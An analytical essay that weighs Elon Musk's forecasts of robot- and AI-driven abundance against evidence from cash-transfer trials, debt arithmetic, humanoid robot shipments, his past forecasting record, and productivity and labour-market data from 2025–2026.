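Daron Acemoglu would rather prevent the problem. He has long argued that companies and governments choose what kind of technology to develop, and could choose tools that make nurses, electricians and teachers better at their jobs. In 2020 he and two co-authors estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 to 34%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that did the job slightly worse. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites similar findings of "inefficient automation".

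Evening out those tax rates makes sense whether or not Musk is right, since nobody gains from a worse machine that exists only for tax reasons. But it wouldn't help much if robots became better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments can usefully steer technology while labour still has value, but conclude that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Acemoglu's policy therefore suits a future in which AI has the modest effects he forecasts.

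### What happens when people get cash

Researchers have given people money without conditions in dozens of trials. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund, ran the most relevant American one. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. All the participants were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes, and OpenResearch chose by lottery who got the larger sum.

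The economist Eva Vivalt and four co-authors reported the effects on work in 2024. The share of recipients with a job was 2 percentage points lower than in the control group, and recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their partners' hours fell by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. The payments reduced work but did not cause widespread quitting. A companion study found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

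In a German trial, about 120 people who received €1,200 a month for three years kept working 40 hours a week, as did the comparison group. In Finland's trial, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years and kept it if they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, but a change in the benefit rules that year makes the result hard to interpret.

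None of these trials can show what would happen if everyone got the money. Nobody in Texas paid higher taxes to fund the payments. A thousand recipients across two states are too few to push up rents, but landlords could raise them if every tenant had another $1,000 a month. People who know the money will stop after three years also have a good reason to keep their jobs. And $12,000 a year is a basic income at best, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of $100,000 a year.

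In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households across 653 villages. At their peak, the payments equalled about 15% of local output. Dennis Egger and four co-authors found in 2022 that local prices rose by only about 0.1%, and that people who received nothing also became better off because their neighbours spent more in their shops. But the money came from abroad, and the shops could already serve more customers. Alaska pays a dividend to its whole population. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it left total employment unchanged and increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, though the payment is too small to live on.

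### Life without work

Musk worries about this himself. In Paris in 2024 he asked, if computers and robots can do everything better than you, "does your life have meaning?" The OpenResearch trial provides little evidence on this question, because about seven in ten recipients still had a job.

An experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh partly supports his worry. Reshmaan Hussam and three co-authors gave one group of refugees paid work, gave a second group the same money without the work, and gave a third only a small fee. They reported in 2022 that the work clearly improved people's mental health while the cash alone did not. When the paid work ended, two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

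Evidence from Germany suggests that losing social standing can hurt more than losing work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed long-term unemployed people who reached retirement. Their routines and incomes hardly changed, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. As retirees, they were no longer expected to have a job. In a society where nobody needed a job, being without work might feel more like retirement than unemployment.

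These findings are fairly consistent. The refugees had nothing else to do and were forbidden most ordinary jobs, so work gave them a rare chance to be useful. A rich society could offer many more ways to be useful without pay, such as coaching a football team or looking after a grandchild. It is uncertain whether enough people would do such things, and those in their twenties, who have no career to look back on, may find it hardest.

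The worry could be a reason to pay only people who work. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that this would make sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as a daily routine, or benefits for others, such as a more stable society. Otherwise, people are better off getting the money and choosing for themselves whether to work.

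### Whether only robots can solve the national debt

The payments would come on top of a large national debt. In February 2026 Musk said the United States was "totally screwed" without AI and robots (Lange, 2026, *"Without AI and Robots, We're Totally Screwed," Elon Musk Warns*). In October he told Isaacson that his time at DOGE had shown that the government can't cut its deficit, and that he had got carried away (Stan, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*). He repeated the claim at Tesla's shareholder meeting in early December.

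Kommersant reports that US government debt stood at $40.05 trillion in August, twice as much as in January 2017. Musk put the yearly deficit at $2 trillion and said that interest on the debt now costs more than defence and intelligence.

Faster growth would help contain the debt. A $2 trillion deficit adds 5% a year to a $40 trillion debt, so the debt stops growing relative to the economy if output in dollars also grows by 5%, which takes 3% real growth with 2% inflation. If the deficit stays at its present share of output, dollar growth of 4% a year would eventually raise the debt from about 125% of output to 163%. Dollar growth of 12%, or about 10% after inflation, would lower it to 58%, even if the large deficits continued indefinitely.

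That result assumes that interest rates stay where they are. Few investors would lend to the Treasury at 4% if they could buy robots that earned 40%. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. Old bonds would keep their low rates, but about a third of the American debt falls due within a year, and the Treasury would have to borrow that money again at the new rate. At 10%, a debt of 125% of output would cost 12.5% of output a year in interest, which is half of what American governments collect in tax.

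Growth would also have to produce tax revenue. If robots raised output by replacing workers, the wage taxes that provide most federal revenue could shrink while the economy boomed. Lange similarly argues that Musk's solution depends on conditions unrelated to technology.

The word "only" is wrong in any case. Taxes in rich countries average about 34% of output. If the United States collected that much instead of 25%, it would raise almost $3 trillion more a year, enough to turn the deficit into a surplus. Voters may refuse, and Musk could fairly say that DOGE's failure shows how hard it is to cut spending instead. But the country has reduced a debt of this kind before. Federal debt held by the public fell from 106% of output in 1946 to less than 25% in 1974, thanks to ordinary growth, some inflation and fairly small deficits.

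Musk's plan would make the problem harder. At today's output, a universal income of $100,000 a year would cost 17 times the annual deficit that he says is bankrupting the country.

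## Humanoid robots so far, and Musk's record of forecasts

Musk's answer to the national debt, like his other promises, depends on billions of robots doing useful work. By the end of September 2026, manufacturers worldwide had made about 55,000 humanoid robots, and most of them perform, greet visitors or help train other robots.

That total relies on figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted 16,000 robots installed that year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Manufacturers had made perhaps a thousand or two before 2025.

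Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ a lot. The lowest is 19,100 worldwide, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint's figure is 22,000, and the research firm IDC's is nearly 25,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that claims 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a figure of 40,000 from another Chinese industry report. The firms probably disagree about what to count, since some "humanoids" have wheels instead of legs and some are half the height of a person.

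### Who makes them, and at what price

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). AgiBot shipped about 9,700 and Unitree more than 7,000. The next three companies, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju, are also Chinese, and each shipped roughly 1,000 or fewer. AgiBot took less than three months to go from its 10,000th robot to its 15,000th, though that count includes models that aren't humanoid.

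The American companies shipped far fewer robots in 2025. Tesla and Figure, a Californian start-up, each shipped a few hundred at most, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). In August 2026, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, about ten times as many as in the spring, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. AgiBot, the market leader, averaged about 370 a week in the first half of the year, so Tesla may now build robots about as fast. But Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and data collection. The few that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

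Chan reports that some Chinese humanoid robots cost less than $6,000, while EngineAI charges about $26,600 for a basic full-sized robot and Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for one with finely controlled hands. Morgan Stanley put the average price in China at $46,000 in 2025 and expects it to fall to about $21,000 by 2050. A few robots already cost less than the $20,000 that Musk's supporters hope for, but they are small and mostly walk, dance and serve as research equipment.

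### What they do for pay

According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and data production, in which people steer robots through tasks to record examples for other robots to learn from. About 19% served or guided customers, 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses together received only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots.

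AgiBot has robots in several of these roles. More than 300 of them entertain visitors and give tours at a theme park in southern China, and 100 guide shoppers in Asda supermarkets, where one model works more than ten hours a day. Others inspect tablets on a production line in Nanchang, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Shops, theme parks and public places also accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Robots that greet shoppers do real jobs, but they don't add to the supply of houses or food.

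Figure has published one of the most detailed accounts of humanoid robots doing a factory job. For 11 months, its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had worked more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and placed more than 99% of them correctly. The forearm broke more often than any other component of the robots.

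Even if a single robot did all of that work, it worked only about 1,400 hours a year. At that rate, the $25,000 robot in the earlier example would have to clear about $18 an hour, instead of $4.50, to earn back its price in a year.

The Digit robot, made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has done paid warehouse work since 2024. By late 2025, Digit had moved 100,000 plastic boxes at a site in Georgia. That is fewer than 300 per working day, which a person could move in a few hours.

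Companies seldom publish how often people have to help their robots. A customer in Beijing who tried a robot cleaning service told Chan that the robot could sort shoes and change rubbish bags, but a human cleaner came too. The company 1X, which began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, planned to have remote operators take over chores that the robot couldn't yet do. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely helped control the Optimus robots that mixed with guests.

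Most humanoid robots also run for only a few hours on a charge. Unitree's G1 lasts about two hours, and Figure claims about five for its latest model. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that several manufacturers have adopted batteries that can be swapped without switching the robot off. Battery life is therefore unlikely to hold robots back for long.

### Why physical work is harder

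At a half marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people, and 38% of the teams let their robots navigate entirely by themselves, IDC reports. Six months later, Tesla's engineers were still struggling to make a durable hand.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of mismatch in 1988. He noted that making computers perform like adults on intelligence tests was comparatively easy, but giving them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving was very hard. Evolution has refined those skills over hundreds of millions of years, so people use them without knowing how, and nobody can write down the rules for a task like picking a ripe tomato out of a crowded bag.

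A large part of the problem is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them far more than they realise. In one demonstration, a woman with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to strike a match, though she could see it clearly. A robot with good cameras but few touch sensors has a similar handicap.

The hand also has to last. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, Musk said that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that, unlike skin, they can't heal. A Tesla engineer added that the custom gears were still not reliable enough. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk's list of unsolved problems included keeping a robot from wearing out after a month of use.

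Small differences in reliability have a large effect on cost. Suppose a robot makes one movement every ten seconds during an eight-hour shift, or 2,880 in all, and gets 99% of them right. It will make about 29 mistakes. If each takes a worker five minutes to put right, she will spend 2.4 hours a day on that robot, and can look after only three. If the robot gets 99.9% right, she can look after 33. (A chatbot's user can simply ask again. Nobody can ask again for a dropped wine glass.)

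Safety concerns also slow the use of humanoid robots. A factory can usually make an ordinary robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a 60-kilogram robot on two legs may then fall over, possibly onto someone nearby. Companies have therefore kept many humanoids away from people, behind barriers or in separate areas, where a human shape loses much of its advantage.

Robots also have far less data to learn from than chatbots. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A person reading nonstop would need roughly 85,000 years, or 750 million hours, to read that much text. People had already written that text for other reasons, but there is no comparable record of what hands do and feel. IDC puts China's collection of robot training data at tens of thousands of hours.

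Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Ten thousand robots practising 16 hours a day would take about 13 years to collect 750 million hours, but a million would take 47 days. The comparison is rough, because an hour of practice isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but it suggests that the data shortage could end quickly once there are enough robots. Tesla never had this problem with its cars, because people bought them to drive and supplied the data for free. Few people have a reason to buy a humanoid robot before it can do anything useful.

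### How robots learn

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs motor commands many times a second. Developers often start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can already recognize a cup. They then use several kinds of data to train it to move.

The most direct training data come from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times with a headset and hand controllers, and the model learns to predict the person's next movement. This works well until the robot makes a small mistake. If it leaves a cup in a position that never came up in the demonstrations, it may then make a larger mistake, because the model has no example of how to recover.

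Robots can practice in simulation, where their mistakes do no damage. Thousands of virtual copies try to walk at once, and the training program rewards those that stay upright. Developers vary the friction of the floor and the weight of the limbs so that real conditions fall within the range covered in training. Walking has improved greatly this way, but hands have improved less, because a wet sponge or a crumpled shirt is much harder to simulate than a floor.

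Videos of people doing chores are plentiful and show the order of the steps, but not how hard to squeeze. Some developers also use video to train world models, which let a robot predict the result of a movement before making it. Counterpoint Research expects combining world models with vision-language-action models to help robots with tasks for which they have few or no examples.

Published results show how much robots depend on training with similar objects and settings. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested its RT-2 model on objects, backgrounds and settings that its robot training had not included. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous model. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. After training in about 100 other homes, the robots' model did nearly as well as one trained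 in the test homes, but it still made many mistakes.

Later that year, Physical Intelligence let its robots learn from their own attempts as well as from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work they completed per hour and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. But in a late 2025 contest, programs had to complete 50 long household chores in simulation, and the winner scored 26%, counting partial credit.

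Robot models have improved since then, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can do now. But Tesla still has the same difficulty. Lambert reports that the robots leaving its production line in September 2026 could not handle general tasks. A robot that makes coffee for 13 hours can earn money in a café, but Musk's prediction requires robots that can also do many other jobs, such as fixing plumbing.

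### Counting the doublings

In September 2026, Musk predicted that there would be more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*). His December forecast was for billions in 10 to 15 years.

Going from 55,000 robots to 1 billion takes 14.2 doublings. The table shows where different growth rates lead, if no robots wear out.

| Growth a year | Robots in 2036 | Robots in 2041 | Years to reach 1 billion |
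|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 million | 8.6 million | 29 |
| 70% | 11 million | 157 million | 18 |
| 100% | 56 million | 1.8 billion | 14 |
| 200% | 3.2 billion | 790 billion | 9 |

The starting number makes little difference to how long this takes. Growing from 100,000 robots, a total that Counterpoint expected the industry to pass by 2027, to 1 billion takes 13.3 doublings, which means 13 years at one doubling a year or 27 years at 40% annual growth. The highest count for early 2026 is only about twice the lowest, so choosing one over the other adds or removes about one doubling.

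The number of robots would have to grow by 167% a year to reach a billion by 2036, or by 92% a year to reach it by 2041. The industry is currently growing faster than either rate. Counterpoint Research expects shipments to rise by 210% in 2026, to more than 50,000. Musk's forecast is therefore compatible with present growth, but the number of robots cannot triple every year for long. If it did so until 2041, as in the last row of the table, there would be about 90 robots for every person alive.

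Forecasts for the next few years also support Musk's prediction. In April 2026 IDC expected shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, and by October it had raised this to 750,000, as Gasgoo reports. Growth from 50,000 to 750,000 in four years would mean shipments nearly doubling every year. But Omdia expects only about 2.6 million shipments in 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026), while continued doubling would bring nearly 26 million. Omdia made its forecast before this year's jump in shipments, so it may well be too low, but shipments would have to be ten times higher than it expects for Musk's slower date to remain feasible.

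Other successful products have not kept doubling for anything like 14 years.

| Product | Years | Output at the start | Output at the end | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | 1900–1910 | 4,200 | 181,000 | 46% |
| Tesla cars | 2015–2023 | 51,000 | 1.85 million | 57% |
| iPhones | 2008–2015 | 12 million | 231 million | 53% |
| All smartphones | 2007–2015 | 122 million | 1.4 billion | 36% |

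Tesla's cars may be the closest comparison, because Tesla made about as many cars in 2015 as the world will make humanoid robots in 2026. In 2023 it made 1.85 million, but its sales fell in each of the next two years. American aircraft production doubled every year on average between 1940 and 1944, from about 6,000 planes a year to 96,000, but that took a world war and lasted four years.

The spread of smartphones gives some support to Musk's forecast. By one estimate, a billion were in use by 2012, about 16 years after the first models. A robot is much heavier than a phone, but a billion robots would weigh less than half as much as the motor vehicles that factories make every year. The world's factories could build robots on this scale if they expanded or switched from making other products.

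A billion humanoid robots would require buyers as well as factories. Tesla designed its line in Fremont, California, for a million robots a year, and building a billion would take a hundred such lines running at full speed for ten years. Several experts told Chan that demand already lags behind the capacity to build humanoids, and the Chinese government has warned of a bubble. Robots that build robots could make growth faster than it was for cars or phones, but buyers would still need work for the robots to do.

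### What Musk forecast, and what happened

Musk's earlier forecasts show how much to adjust this one. Geekweek Interia's *Roboty i AI zlikwidują pieniądz do 2036 r. Utopia według Elona Muska* lists several that failed, including those about self-driving cars. The table adds his targets for Optimus and some forecasts that came true, either on time or late.

| When he said it | Forecast | Outcome |
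|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | An Optimus prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one walking in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Optimus production in 2023, he hoped | Tesla had only prototypes |
| June 2024 | Over 1,000 Optimus robots working at Tesla in 2025 | In January 2026 he said they were doing no significant factory work |
| July 2024 | High production of Optimus for other companies in 2026, he hoped | Now due around the end of 2027 |
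| March 2025 | About 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | A few hundred or less shipped in 2025; several hundred built a week by August 2026 |
| October 2015 | Fully self-driving cars in about three years | Not on sale to consumers by August 2026 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 42 registered in Texas in May 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in two metropolitan areas |
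| April 2011 | First launch of the Falcon Heavy rocket in 2013 | February 2018 |
| April 2011 | SpaceX's first astronauts in about three years | May 2020 |
| 2014 | 500,000 Tesla cars a year by 2020 | Tesla made about 510,000 in 2020 |
| March 2017 | A giant battery for South Australia within 100 days of signing | Finished on time |
| July 2017 | 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Reached in mid-2018 |

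The Optimus targets have slipped by about a year every year, though the current date has held since October. Hale's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (2026) reports that in early December Musk again said Tesla would build a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, but gave no number of robots. Tesla's quarterly report shows a dash instead of a capacity figure for Optimus. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that Tesla calls the present stage an "Early Ramp".

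Without a number in Musk's forecast, it will be hard to tell in 2027 whether he was right. Tesla's managers hoped to exceed 1,000 robots a week by the end of 2026. That rate would produce about 50,000 a year, the figure Musk originally gave for 2026. By his own account, the full rate of 20,000 a week is at least a year away.

Six years after the deadline in Musk's robotaxi forecast, Tesla had registered one robotaxi in Texas for every 24,000 he had promised in total. Waymo, Google's sister company, had 577 there on the same day, according to Geekweek Interia. Driverless taxis were possible, as Musk had said, but he was wrong about when they would come and which company would lead. The same could happen with robots, and his prediction of abundance doesn't require Tesla to make them.

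He has also achieved, years later than planned, things that many experts considered impractical. SpaceX intended to recover and reuse the first stage of its Falcon 1 rocket, which first flew in 2006. It didn't land a booster until December 2015, with the larger Falcon 9, and didn't fly one again until March 2017. SpaceX has since landed boosters more than 500 times, and its competitors are still trying to catch up.

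These delays suggest a rough correction to Musk's forecast of a billion robots in 10 to 15 years. The Falcon Heavy and the first astronauts each took about three times as long as he had forecast, and the Model 3 target took about twice as long. If the robots also take two to three times as long, they will arrive between 2046 and 2071. Growth of 40% a year would reach a billion in about 2055. The correction uses only a few cases, and it is generous to Musk because all of them eventually succeeded. He did better when the task was to produce more of something that already worked, such as cars or batteries, and worst when the product still depended on an unsolved problem in AI, as Optimus does.

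(Some lists of his failures are unfair. Geekweek Interia includes a forecast from 2011 that SpaceX would send a person to Mars within 10 to 12 years. In that interview Musk gave ten years as the best case and 15 to 20 as the worst, so he has until 2031.)

### What Musk stands to gain

In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion, with more than 75% of votes in favor. It consists of 12 blocks of shares, each equal to about 1% of the company. To earn a block, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one of several business targets. One target is to deliver a million robots. Others are a million robotaxis in commercial service, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software, 20 million cars, and several levels of profit.

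His forecasts can directly raise Tesla's market value. If investors believe that Tesla will sell hundreds of millions of robots, they will pay more for its shares years before it delivers them. Tesla's car sales have been falling, so its share price depends heavily on robots and self-driving. Musk already owns a large stake, so he would gain from a higher share price even without the award.

The award also suggests more modest expectations, with a target of a million robots over ten years. If there were a billion robots by 2036 and Tesla had made a tenth of them, its output would be a hundred times the target. A pay target is a minimum, not a forecast, but Tesla's directors evidently considered making a million robots difficult enough to reward.

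Tangermann (2026), in *There's a Huge Economic Problem With Tesla's Cybercabs*, reports that Tesla wants entrepreneurs to buy fleets of its robotaxi, the Cybercab, and questions whether those businesses would be profitable. In 2019 Musk estimated that a robotaxi could earn its owner about $30,000 a year. A company that could build such a car for less than that would usually do better to keep it than sell it, unless it needed the cash or wanted somebody else to take the risk. Buyers could likewise ask why Tesla would sell a robot that Musk calls an infinite money glitch.

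None of this shows that the forecast is false. Many drugs work even though their makers profit from saying so, but regulators still require trials because a company would praise its drug either way. Musk would likewise have reason to predict billions of robots whether or not he expected them, so his confidence is weak evidence. Repeat sales, hours worked without help and how long the robots' hands last would be much stronger evidence, and Tesla could publish figures for all of them.

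His interest also makes his admissions of problems with Optimus more credible, because he gains nothing by telling investors that the hands don't last, that the design is still changing or that deliveries will start a year later than he had hoped. He also knows more about the robot than almost anyone outside Tesla, so he is probably right when he says it isn't ready.

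## What economic data and forecasts show

The world's 55,000 humanoid robots are too few to affect national statistics, so any early sign of abundance would have to come from AI that does work on computers. In late 2026 the American economy was growing fast and corporate profits were rising. But productivity was growing at about its usual pace, and housing and medical care were still getting more expensive.

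US productivity, or output per hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. That would be exceptional if it lasted, but quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the full year it grew by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, close to the average since 1947. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double and 111 years to rise tenfold. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a third-quarter rate of only 0.3% in manufacturing, where robots should eventually matter most.

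US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economist Menzie Chinn reported an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP* (2026). Other countries had no boom either. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year, and output per worker in the euro area grew by less than 1% in 2025.

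American prices over the year to June 2026 changed as follows, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count.

| What people buy | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Drugs and medical supplies | −2.1% |
| Used cars and trucks | −1.8% |
| New vehicles | +0.5% |
| All goods except food and energy | +0.8% |
| Medical services | +2.9% |
| Housing | +3.3% |
| Electricity | +4.0% |

Prices of services are rising faster than prices of goods, as Baumol described. This pattern is decades old, so AI can't be the main cause. Hourly pay rose by about 3%, which means an hour's work buys slightly more manufactured goods than a year earlier but about as much housing and medical care.

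The general fall in prices that Musk expects hasn't begun. Inflation was 3.7% in the year to September, partly because energy prices had risen by 20.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Excluding food and energy, it was 2.6%. Prices rose by another 0.4% in October. That month has no annual figure because a government shutdown interrupted data collection in 2025, according to Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026).

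### Jobs and the workers' share

The number of American jobs fell by 6,000 in November 2026, after rising by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) nevertheless put unemployment at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The rate fell because about a million people left the labour force, not because more people had jobs.

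An ageing population and lower immigration are likelier explanations for this than AI. If AI were pushing people out of work, more of them should want a job and be unable to find one. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, and the share of adults working or looking for work has hardly changed since January. Health care alone accounted for nearly half of the jobs added over the previous year, which fits the bottleneck argument.

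The labour share has changed more, falling to 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* compares this with 63.9% in early 2000. On a different measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits but covers the whole economy, workers received 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that pay also rose more slowly than prices.

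AI explains at most a small part of the fall in workers' share of US income. Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, investment and companies' reluctance to hire after overstaffing in the pandemic, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

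### Building data centres and using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. If a company spends $10 billion on one and $6 billion of that goes on imported chips, the project adds $4 billion to GDP that year. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it again adds $4 billion to GDP but nothing to growth. A building boom therefore raises growth only while spending keeps rising.

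The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only 4% of GDP. Excluding them, growth was close to zero. He warned that this exaggerates AI's importance, because without the boom, cheaper electricity and lower interest rates would have helped other businesses. His calculation also leaves out imports. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs subtracted them and put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at roughly nothing. Imports may also have offset much of the AI investment in the third quarter of 2026, when they rose and private domestic spending grew at a rate of 5.8%, though not all of that spending was on AI.

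The benefit of using AI should appear in productivity. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who regularly survey American workers about their use of AI, estimated in late 2025 that generative AI saved 1.6% of all working hours. If people spent the saved time working, this would be enough to have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, which is useful but far too little to transform the economy.

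AI has become much cheaper. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching the 2022 version of ChatGPT on a standard test of knowledge fell 280-fold in under two years. But data centres have made electricity more expensive in some places. The independent market monitor for PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., calculated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers had to pay to guarantee enough power in 2025–26.

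### What happens inside firms

The best-known productivity gains come from single tasks. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,200 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and by around 30% for the least experienced.

In early 2025, the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers had to do in software projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. METR's February 2026 follow-up suggested that tasks now took returning developers about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error included no gain. By then, some developers were refusing to take part because they might have to work without AI. The true benefit was probably larger,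 since the people who gained most were the most likely to refuse.

The effects are smaller across whole companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than four in five had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

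*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 European firms by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, is more encouraging. It found that AI raised output per worker by about 4%, or about two years of normal American productivity growth, without reducing employment, at least in the short run. Well-run firms tend to adopt AI early, which makes AI look more effective than it is, so the economists predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms.

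*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to government records of their pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but neither their pay nor their hours had changed noticeably two years after ChatGPT's release.

### The first rung

Young workers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment fell by 13% after late 2022 relative to young people in less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The study compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year at one company can't explain the result.

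Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. Among 285,000 American firms, they identified those that had advertised for people to introduce AI. Within six quarters, these firms' junior employment had fallen by roughly 8% compared with other firms, mainly because these firms hired fewer beginners.

Both results are hard to interpret because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring just as ChatGPT arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they left technology companies out, so these changes are probably not the whole explanation. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and colleagues, 2025) found little disruption in the country's overall mix of occupations, but a change confined to beginners in a few occupations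 would barely affect that mix.

It is no easier to detect in the official figures. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4% in the year to November 2026, but this leaves out younger graduates, who make up most of those looking for a first job.

Most of these studies use data from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. They are good evidence that the first three years brought no abundance, but weaker evidence about what the next three will bring.

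### Why faster work need not make a country richer

A programmer might spend a third of her week writing code. If AI halves that time, it saves a sixth of her week. If programmers earn 2% of the nation's pay, the saving is worth about 0.3% of all pay, even if every programmer gets it.

Her company may not get even that gain, because other people have to check the extra code and customers have to want what it does. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, studied more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, but reviews took 91% longer, and their companies as a whole showed no clear improvement.

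Companies also take years to reorganise. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 how slowly factories benefited from electricity. Steam-powered factories had arranged their machines around one long rotating shaft, and many owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the floor to suit the work. AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. But only about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau around the start of 2026 that they had recently used it, so most of the reorganising was still to come.

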